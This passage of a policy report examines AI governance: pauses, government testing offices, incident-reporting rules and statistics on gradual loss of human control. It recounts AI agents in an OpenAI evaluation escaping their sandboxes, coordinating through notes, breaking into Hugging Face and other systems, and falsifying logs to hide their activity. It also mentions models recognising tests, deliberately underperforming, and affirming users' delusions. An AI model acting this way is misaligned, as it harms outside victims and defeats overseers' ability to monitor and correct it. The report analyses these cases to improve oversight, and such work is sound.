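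Second Thoughts describes a similar recent case. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, the world had a huge chip industry, vast amounts of digital text and workplaces that ran on computers, so progress was very fast once language models became useful. The supply of computing for AI has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. If that continued through a two-year pause, developers would have 25 times as much computing at the end. With training methods also improving threefold a year, the first model after the pause could have about 225 times as much effective computing as the last one before it.

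That figure overstates the danger in some respects. Companies would order fewer chips if they could not train with them, though demand from paying customers would keep many factories busy. If the pause also covered research into more efficient training, as MIRI's agreement would, the factor would fall to 25. A jump also would not cancel the benefit of the delay if alignment researchers had used the time well. But a method that works reliably on the models of 2026 might still fail on one trained with a hundred times as much computing, and nobody would have had the chance to test it on models in between.

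How a pause ends therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. Lifting all limits on a single date would invite this kind of leap. OpenAI's idea of a limit that rises as safeguards improve would release the backlog in smaller steps, with time to test each new generation before the next. But the regulator would have to enforce the limit against companies that had many times more computing power than they were allowed to use. The more chips these companies acquired, the faster they could finish a model once they decided to break the rules.

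## State technical capacity

*State technical capacity* is a government's own staff, access and tools for testing AI systems and measuring their effects. A compute threshold, a chip licence or a pause works only if a government employs people who can administer it. They have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, judge whether a new model is dangerous, and notice when ministries and banks start to depend on AI. So far the British and American governments have built this capacity mainly to look for dangerous models, which helps against an abrupt loss of control but provides little information about a gradual one.

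### From money to a usable judgement

Most of the money has to be spent on staff, and qualified people could earn far more at an AI company. Winter and Bullock write that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wants to recruit experts for short "tours of duty" instead of whole careers, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

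These experts need access to models before public release, preferably including versions without the usual safeguards, since a thief could remove those safeguards. They also need test environments in which an AI agent can act without harming anyone. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor explains why agents are harder to test than chatbots. Older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but an agent can do that and still make a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

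Legal powers determine whether a developer has to cooperate and whether anybody has to act on the result. Testing stops a dangerous model only if every step succeeds, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that testers get a dangerous model in time, a 50 percent chance that they then recognise the danger, and a 25 percent chance that officials then act. The arrangement would stop 10 percent of dangerous models. Better tests that raised the chance of recognising the danger to 70 percent would bring the total to 14 percent, while doubling the chance that officials act would bring it to 20 percent.

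In June 2026, the American government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, then fully rescinded the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The government's own testing office seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results apparently had little effect.

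### The British, American and European offices

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISSI | Few but highly skilled, with no permanent director | Trouble hiring technical experts, with a 60-member outside panel to help |
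| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement, for up to 30 days before wider release | Reports that developers owe under the AI Act's Code of Practice |

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was called CAISI until recently. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 30 November that it gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer, which also counts the loan, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The British figures in the table come from DSIT, the department that runs the institute, except for the extra £120 million, which AFP reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread that sum over the four years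 to 2029/30, the institute would have £90 million a year.

The difference shows in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISSI, according to Transformer. The British institute can't compel developers either, but it has access to people who can. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He plans to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

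CAISSI has been losing independence. In April the White House removed CAISSI's new director after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. By November the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

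The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but Winter and Bullock say the EU is struggling to fill important technical posts. They blame slow procedures and political pressure to hire proportionally from every member state. The law also leaves some cases unclear because it regulates models rather than companies, and it's often hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that the European Commission has appointed 60 outside experts to support enforcement. That helps, but the Office can't make good use of its right to evaluate models without staff who can do it well.

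### What became of the $100 million

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISSI into law and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

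The bill that deals with CAISSI would authorise only $20 million a year, down from $100 million in the June draft. A House rule prevents committees from exceeding a ceiling set by the members who control spending. Obernolte proposed an amendment to restore the $100 million but withdrew it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but by mid-September none of the package had reached the House floor. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Republicans hoped to pass the legislation before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January. The article still gives the budget as $100 million. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately in either case.

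Even so, the smaller bill would double the office's regular budget and make the office harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That stability might also help it recruit.

Another bill, Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, would require developers of powerful models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers now decide whether to submit a model, since the president's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the mandatory review would become a formality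 without enough staff.

### What testing delivers against an abrupt loss

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed models at hacking. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

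A minister can use an estimate of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. When a closed model can first break into a certain kind of system, hospitals and power companies have perhaps four to seven months to repair their defences before anyone can download a model with similar skill. If the gap keeps narrowing, they will have less time.

But the comparison measures only capability, so it could not have shown whether a model intended to use its skill against people. The estimate would also have been wrong if a model had deliberately performed badly.

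Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers who try 180 tasks, the number of runs in the blackmail test described earlier, have an 84 percent chance of never seeing it. They would need to run about 3,000 tasks and examine every step of each to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. If a million users gave the model one task each, it would do something dangerous about 1,000 times.

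Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested, as it did in the blackmail test. State testers would need access to the model's internal activity to suppress that recognition.

Testing before release can also come too late, because developers use their models internally first. Dave Kasten, an AI policy commentator quoted in Transformer, points out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. In July, an agent using an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (discussed under information sharing) during OpenAI's own test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A government office that sees only nearly finished products would have had no chance to prevent the break-in.

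### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could watch models during this earlier period. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

It is unclear how far either company has carried this out. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that both men were promoting the work of independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. A company could therefore withdraw an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. The White House accord of September doesn't prevent this, since it relies on self-policing and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

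A law could make the access permanent. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would require developers of the largest models to undergo review by independent organisations. Under the draft, CAISSI would have licensed these reviewers. Winter and Bullock note that even the best-known proposals for private oversight depend on a competent public office to do the licensing. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Embedded evaluators therefore make more sense as an extension of state capacity than as a cheaper substitute.

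### Statistics for a gradual loss

To detect a gradual loss of control, a government needs to know how much of the economy and of its own work still depends on people. Testing a model before release can't measure this. The evidence would come from statistics offices, tax authorities and ministries, and much of it doesn't exist yet.

Labour's share of income is the best established of these measures. Statisticians add up what workers earn and divide it by everything the economy produces. The series is long and comparable between countries, but the share falls only after people have lost wages. It can also miss wages becoming concentrated among fewer people. If clerks lose $10 billion in wages while a small number of AI engineers gain $10 billion, labour's share stays the same, although far fewer people have any economic leverage.

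Firms' use of AI should show up earlier. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. It originally asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and later broadened the question to any business function. A company that used AI only for bookkeeping could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The published rate would therefore rise at the changeover even if no company had changed how it used AI, so the two parts of the series do not form a single trend.

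A yes-or-no question about AI use also stops being informative once most firms say yes. A retailer that drafts emails with AI gives the same answer as one whose AI system chooses suppliers, sets prices and schedules staff. Statisticians would learn more by asking which tasks AI does without human approval, and whether the firm still employs anyone who could do them. The June draft would direct the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use. Britain plans to spend £10 million a year on studying how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is one-sixth of the AI Security Institute's annual funding before its October increase.

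The largest gap is in government itself. No statistics office appears to publish the share of official decisions that AI systems make, or the similar figure that Kulveit and colleagues propose for major companies. The June draft would have Congress's auditors evaluate federal agencies' progress in adopting AI and identify laws that hold back innovation. Under such an audit, an office that had handed all its decisions to AI would count as a success.

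Measuring government decisions would be harder than it sounds, because a human signature doesn't show who decided. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month, an AI system recommends an answer to each, and officials sign all of them but change only 20. They may be signing whatever they see, or the system may simply be right almost every time. An auditor could find out by secretly inserting 100 wrong recommendations, in much the same way that researchers plant faults in a model to test their methods. If officials caught 90 of them, people would still be exercising judgement. If they caught 10, the AI system would in effect be deciding claims. Repeating this exercise every year in tax offices, courts and police forces would show whether officials were losing the ability to correct the systems they use. (Whether the state should hand over such work at all is discussed under delegation.)

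### The argument for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock argue, partly from history, that governments should build capacity before writing strict rules. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Outdated rules are also hard to remove. They expect a well-informed government to respond to emergencies with milder measures, and warn that an unprepared one might harm industry without helping the public. The American export controls that lasted less than a month in June fit that warning.

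One objection is that this approach delays binding rules. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills passed by Congress that became law in 2023, so an office that identified a dangerous model might wait a long time for the power to act. Their plan also assumes that governments use the waiting time well, but the US government has kept the office's funding at $10 million for three consecutive years and passed no general law on the most advanced models.

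Winter and Bullock themselves mention an option that would meet much of this objection. Under an *if-then commitment*, lawmakers pass a rule now that takes effect only when a specified condition arises. Congress could, for instance, bar developers from releasing any model that can break into a power grid unaided until they have shown that its safeguards work. The ban would apply as soon as testers found such a model, which would give their findings the legal force they lack today.

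It would be worse to trade existing rules for capacity that may never arrive. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and funding for CAISSI has since shrunk to a fifth of what the draft offered. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state laws before a federal replacement exists. Trahan now proposes to keep any state law stricter than the federal one.

### Capture and abuse

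A testing office can also come to serve the companies it tests, and the risk is high because the office depends on them for access to models and often for staff. British governments have made hiring researchers from leading AI companies a performance target for the institute. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in resources to a new British biosecurity laboratory. That is more than three times the institute's regular annual budget. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but says the evaluators should not be able to "approve or block deployments". A company would then gain the credibility of a government test while still deciding for itself whether to deploy.

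The vulnerabilities that the British institute reports suggest it has not become lenient, and none of this shows otherwise. Publication is probably the best protection against leniency, because it lets outsiders compare what an office found with what the government did next, but CAISSI lost that protection in June.

The more serious worry is that a government could turn its new abilities against its own citizens. Winter and Bullock reply that testing, hiring and collecting reports do not lend themselves to abuse, and that skill at safety evaluations improves a government's ability to protect people more than its ability to threaten them. This is persuasive for a civilian office that publishes its work, but much less so for an intelligence agency, because the skills needed to test a model's hacking ability are also useful for hacking. The NSA is reportedly already using Mythos for offensive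 cyber operations, and Gottheimer's bill would give it early access to every powerful model. In June, President Trump directed agencies to adopt AI faster, replacing an earlier directive on military and intelligence use of AI that centred on civil rights and privacy.

Winter and Bullock's most promising safeguard is to let governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and to ban officials from using any system that does badly on tests of this. Someone would have to test the government's own systems. CAISSI is an obvious candidate, but it could hardly do the job well while reporting to the White House.

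### When capacity helps in both cases

Capacity built only for testing might make a gradual loss of control more likely, because governments partly fund it to speed up adoption. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Kratsios told Congress good standards will "empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries". The British Treasury likewise expects its spending on AI security to help drive adoption by businesses and public services. If a testing office cut the risk of an abrupt loss by 4 percent and raised the risk of a gradual one by 1 percent, its break-even probability would be 20 percent, so most people should still support it. Adding a statistics unit that cut the gradual risk by 2 percent and left the abrupt risk unchanged would make the combination robust.

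Some research already helps with both abrupt and gradual loss of control. The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people. A system trying to seize power would probably need to persuade someone to help it, and persuasive AI could also weaken people's influence over politics and culture without any plan to seize power. Before a model's release, testers could similarly measure how much of a tax inspector's or case worker's job it can do, and warn the ministries most likely to stop hiring. Obernolte describes CAISSI's evaluations as a toolbox for industry regulators, who could use such results to see which of their companies could soon operate without people.

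A government that neglects testing can still catch up later, though slowly and at great expense, but it can't go back and collect statistics on how people worked before AI. If a benefits office first plants wrong recommendations in 2030 to test whether officials notice them, and they catch 40 of 100, nobody will know whether they would have caught 90 in 2026.

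## Information-sharing channels

A testing office usually sees a model shortly before release, but the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were still training or testing their models. Outsiders found out only when an agent broke into their systems or a company decided to tell them. Rules about who must tell whom, and by when, could get this information to outsiders sooner. However, nearly all the existing rules apply only after an incident, so they offer some protection against an abrupt loss of control and very little against a gradual one, which may never produce an incident to report.

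### Who tells whom

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government, California (SB 53) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police and safety agencies in urgent cases | Pass reports to other officials and publish an anonymised yearly summary |
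| Developer to government, New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish yearly reports and enforce parts of the law |
| Developer to government, EU (Code of Practice) | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | Demand more information, evaluate the model, impose fines |
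| Employee to government, California (SB 53) | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law | None | The attorney general or a federal authority | Investigate |
| Developer to developer (Frontier Model Forum) | Whatever a member decides to share | None | Other member companies | Check and repair their own systems |
| State to state (US–China channel) | A "serious" incident, not yet defined | "Prompt" | The other government | Not yet announced |

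The Californian deadlines come from the statute text at Counsel Stack. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its shorter deadline is one of its main differences from California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists only four items for a New York report: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, so a hacked company could file one before anyone knew whose model had attacked it. The New York office may accept federal rules as a substitute for its own, as Davis Polk notes, which would spare developers from reporting the same event twice.

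The American reporting triggers are narrow. The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident in New York's law. Two require a death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of the model. The third is an actual catastrophe, which the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The European Code of Practice suits AI agents better because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

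SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but leaves large gaps. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only if they have good reason to believe the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It does not cover contractors or people who go to a journalist. An engineer who sees something strange but can't yet say it threatens 50 lives would take a personal risk by reporting it.

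Developers share warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but none of them has to send anything by a set date. Antitrust law limits what they can safely discuss. They may warn each other about an attack, but an agreement on when to release or delay a model could look like an agreement to restrict supply. The White House accord of September eased this problem for safety standards. Membership is limited to companies that build the most capable models, which excludes the companies that host, distribute and buy those models, including the best-documented victim of 2026.

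### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The sequence below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and, for the alert of 27 June, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

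| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later resumes its evaluations | OpenAI's security leaders, who don't grasp what the agents have been doing |
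| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and spread until the company shuts them out | Hugging Face, which can't tell whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to Hugging Face, which it notifies | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
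| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one | The public |

Axios reports that the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

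### The delays that mattered

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the announcement of 21 July, and most of that delay occurred inside OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. External reporting rules can't do much about a warning that never reaches the people in charge, but they could give a company a reason to collect such warnings, because somebody would have to sign the report.

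The American rules, as written, would probably not have done even this. Hugging Face lost data and credentials in the attack, but nobody died, so only the deception trigger might have applied. Even that is doubtful, because the agents falsified their logs during an evaluation, and OpenAI could have argued that this exempted the whole incident. A regulator could have replied that the exemption is meant for tests designed to provoke deception, and that this one tested hacking. Developers will keep running into this ambiguity, because they test dangerous abilities in evaluations and may first see dangerous behaviour there.

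When a deadline starts matters more than how long it is. California's 15 days, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the incident to the public. New York's 72 hours, counted from the alert of 27 June, would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. To require a report by 30 June, New York's law would have to cover near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, as well as completed disasters. Aviation authorities collect near-miss reports to get this kind of early warning.

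Triggers that depend on bad intentions would also miss cases like this one. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer because they wrongly believed that the answer alone would not be enough to pass.

A channel between companies would have been most useful in the week of 13 July, when Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, but OpenAI made the connection only after its own alarm went off three days later. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. If Hugging Face had been able to send every large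 developer a description of the intrusion on 13 July and ask them to search their evaluation records, OpenAI might have stopped its agents up to a week sooner and avoided much of the damage to itself.

The fuller report took another five weeks, which is reasonable for a complicated investigation. The first notice can be two sentences long if it reaches the victim quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies' announcements came five days apart and predicts that the case will raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to wait for its lawyers before sending a notice. Some legal protection for early notices might therefore speed them up, but it shouldn't also protect the company from paying for the harm.

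Whistleblower protection would have helped less. The team that noticed the agents in May might not have been covered, and its members would have had to infer a danger of catastrophe from odd messages and unexpected internet traffic. The law would work better for someone who reported the alert of 27 June internally, saw the evaluation continue, and had somewhere safe to take the report next.

### Breaches that surfaced later

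Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The order of events suggests that one company's admission led others to search their records, or at least made it easier for them to speak up. If so, notifying every developer earlier could have uncovered several incidents sooner.

If a developer hires an outside firm to run its tests, either may notice a breach first, and each may assume the other will report it. A contract or law could make both responsible for telling the victim.

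Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government data portal for Medicare, its public health insurance. The two American state laws don't require developers to notify a foreign government of such a breach. Australia and the United States both belong to the international network of AI institutes that several governments set up in 2024. Its members compare testing methods, but they have no duty to tell each other about incidents within a set time. If they accepted that duty, a developer could report an incident once, to its own government, which could then alert the affected country.

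### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China is outside that network, and an AI agent that strayed into a Chinese system could damage international relations more than one that strayed into an Australian system. American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line since a summit near San Francisco in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the first attempt failed at talks in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency line returned in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

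On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI risks and a separate channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

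The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told an interviewer that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The agreement also doesn't supply the missing rules for the channel.

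Experts VOA interviewed about the channel suggest what those rules might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident that involved nuclear command.

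Sisson's distinction is the best argument for the channel. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have found a large, coordinated intrusion by agents running in the United States, and they might well have taken it for a US government operation. A prompt message from the US government could have prevented retaliation. But it could not have sent one before 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, nine days after the intrusion began. For this reason, Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules that make their AI companies report serious incidents.

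Trust is a separate problem, because a government that had launched an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the other side would have little means of checking. Regular contact would help somewhat, since officials who have exchanged routine messages for two years are better able to judge an unusual one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to. Regularly testing the line would cost very little and would show whether anyone answers.

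### Losses that nobody would report

Suppose a city's planning officers overturn 12 percent of an AI system's recommendations in 2026, 7 percent in 2027 and 2 percent in 2028. The system may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. In either case, there is no single event that a developer could report within 72 hours. Nobody has died, the system has deceived no one, and the city may be happy with it. If the same thing happened in every city, the public would lose much of its influence over what gets built, and nothing would trigger the channels described so far.

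To reveal a gradual loss of control, companies and public bodies would have to report on fixed dates, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Developers know what kinds of tasks customers give their models, how often agents act without asking for approval, and how both change from one model to the next. Customers know how many decisions they have delegated and how often their staff overrule the system. Official surveys of AI adoption record little of this. Neither group has much reason to volunteer this information, since a customer may not want to admit that its reviewers approve everything, and a developer's usage figures are valuable to its rivals.

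Reports about a gradual loss of control would need a different recipient from reports about an abrupt one. An emergency office looks for problems it can stop immediately, but a gradual loss is visible only to someone who compares many reports over several years, which a statistics office is better suited to do. It could publish the share of decisions that companies and agencies in each sector delegate to AI, and legislators could decide in advance what share should lead to an inquiry.

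### What Anthropic found in its users' conversations

Anthropic has shown that a developer can produce at least some of these figures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this *situational disempowerment*, which is narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe because it concerns one person in one situation.

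No researcher read the conversations directly. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three problems in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four warning signs, including emotional attachment to the assistant and treating it as an authority. Software then grouped similar cases, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. When Sharma and colleagues checked the method, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the first filter kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations.

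Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, for instance when the assistant confirmed a user's conviction that a conspiracy was following them. This risk appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases each day. In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, that the user had taken an action they might not stand by. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it.

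Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Changes in the models, changes in who gave ratings, or growing trust in AI could explain the rise. Users also rated these riskier conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to please users may be making them more common.

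The method counts ratings one level apart as agreement, such as "severe" from the model and "moderate" from a person, so it can't support fine distinctions. The rates for actual harm are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because people who regret taking the assistant's advice may never come back to say so. Since the study looks at single conversations, it also can't show how the cases are spread among people, which would greatly affect the right response. If they were spread evenly, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one severe distortion of belief in a year. If most of them occurred in a small group of vulnerable people, that group would be at high risk and nearly everyone else would be safe.

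The study's greatest limitation for judging a gradual loss of control is what it counts as harmless. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations and had almost none of the problems that the study measures, but people are quickly handing this work to AI. A company that replaced its programmers with Claude would add thousands of technical conversations to the total, which would lower the measured rate of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately and act on their values. That rule is sensible for a study of individuals, but the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing comes from being needed. A government would have to collect figures on how much work people delegate to AI as well as the figures in this study.

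### The harms of sharing

An account of how agents escaped can help others repeat the attack. Models may read it too. After reaching the internet, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code behind the test they were taking. Reports should therefore separate outcomes from methods. Victims need to know what the agents took and what to repair, and regulators need to know how serious the breach was, but only the people who fix the weakness need to know exactly how it works. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses before it described them. Under SB 53, only officials with a specific need can see reports about a developer's internal use of its models. Sharing information safely is harder between rival governments, and Triolo thinks how long the US–China channel lasts will depend on how both sides protect sensitive information.

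A lack of reports can also create false confidence. Suppose developers' agents break into outside systems ten times in a year. If developers have a 30 percent chance of noticing each breach, and report half of those they notice, there is about a 20 percent chance that the government receives no reports. An official might then tell parliament that there had been no breaches when there had been ten. Regulators can reduce this risk by checking how well developers detect their own failures, for example by staging a harmless breach and seeing whether the developer reports it.

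Sharing could also speed up the race. A rival who is warned that a model has broken into a well-defended system learns that such a model exists, and may respond by working faster. Bessent already argues that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The reaction to Mythos offers some hope, since it brought the two governments back to talks. Rivals also often learn about new capabilities anyway, because companies advertise them. Suppose faster warnings cut the risk of an abrupt loss of control by 3 percent and the extra racing adds back 1 percent. The channel would still be worth having under the abrupt picture, with a net benefit of +2.

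Publishing figures on delegation could similarly speed up a gradual loss of control. If a statistics office announced that 60 percent of insurers now settle claims without human approval, the remaining insurers might conclude that they were falling behind. Leaving out company names would not help, because the overall percentage is enough to create the pressure. Publishing the figures late would weaken this effect, and so would publishing error rates next to them, so that managers could see how often early adopters had made mistakes. Privacy is a more serious concern. A government that received conversations rather than rates would have a record of its citizens' fears, illnesses and political opinions. Anthropic's method shows that governments don't need the conversations, since the company can do the counting itself and send only totals, with outside auditors checking how it counts.

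### Whether one system could carry both

A single law could require developers to send both kinds of information, since both need the same staff to compile them, the same secure connection to the government, and the same penalties for false reports. But incident reports have to arrive within hours and stay partly secret, while figures on delegation are most useful when published regularly. An office that handled both would probably neglect the delegation figures, because an AI agent inside a hospital network would seem more urgent than a small change in a quarterly table. It would be safer to have developers file both through one system that sends incident reports to a round-the-clock desk and delegation figures to a statistics office with its own budget.

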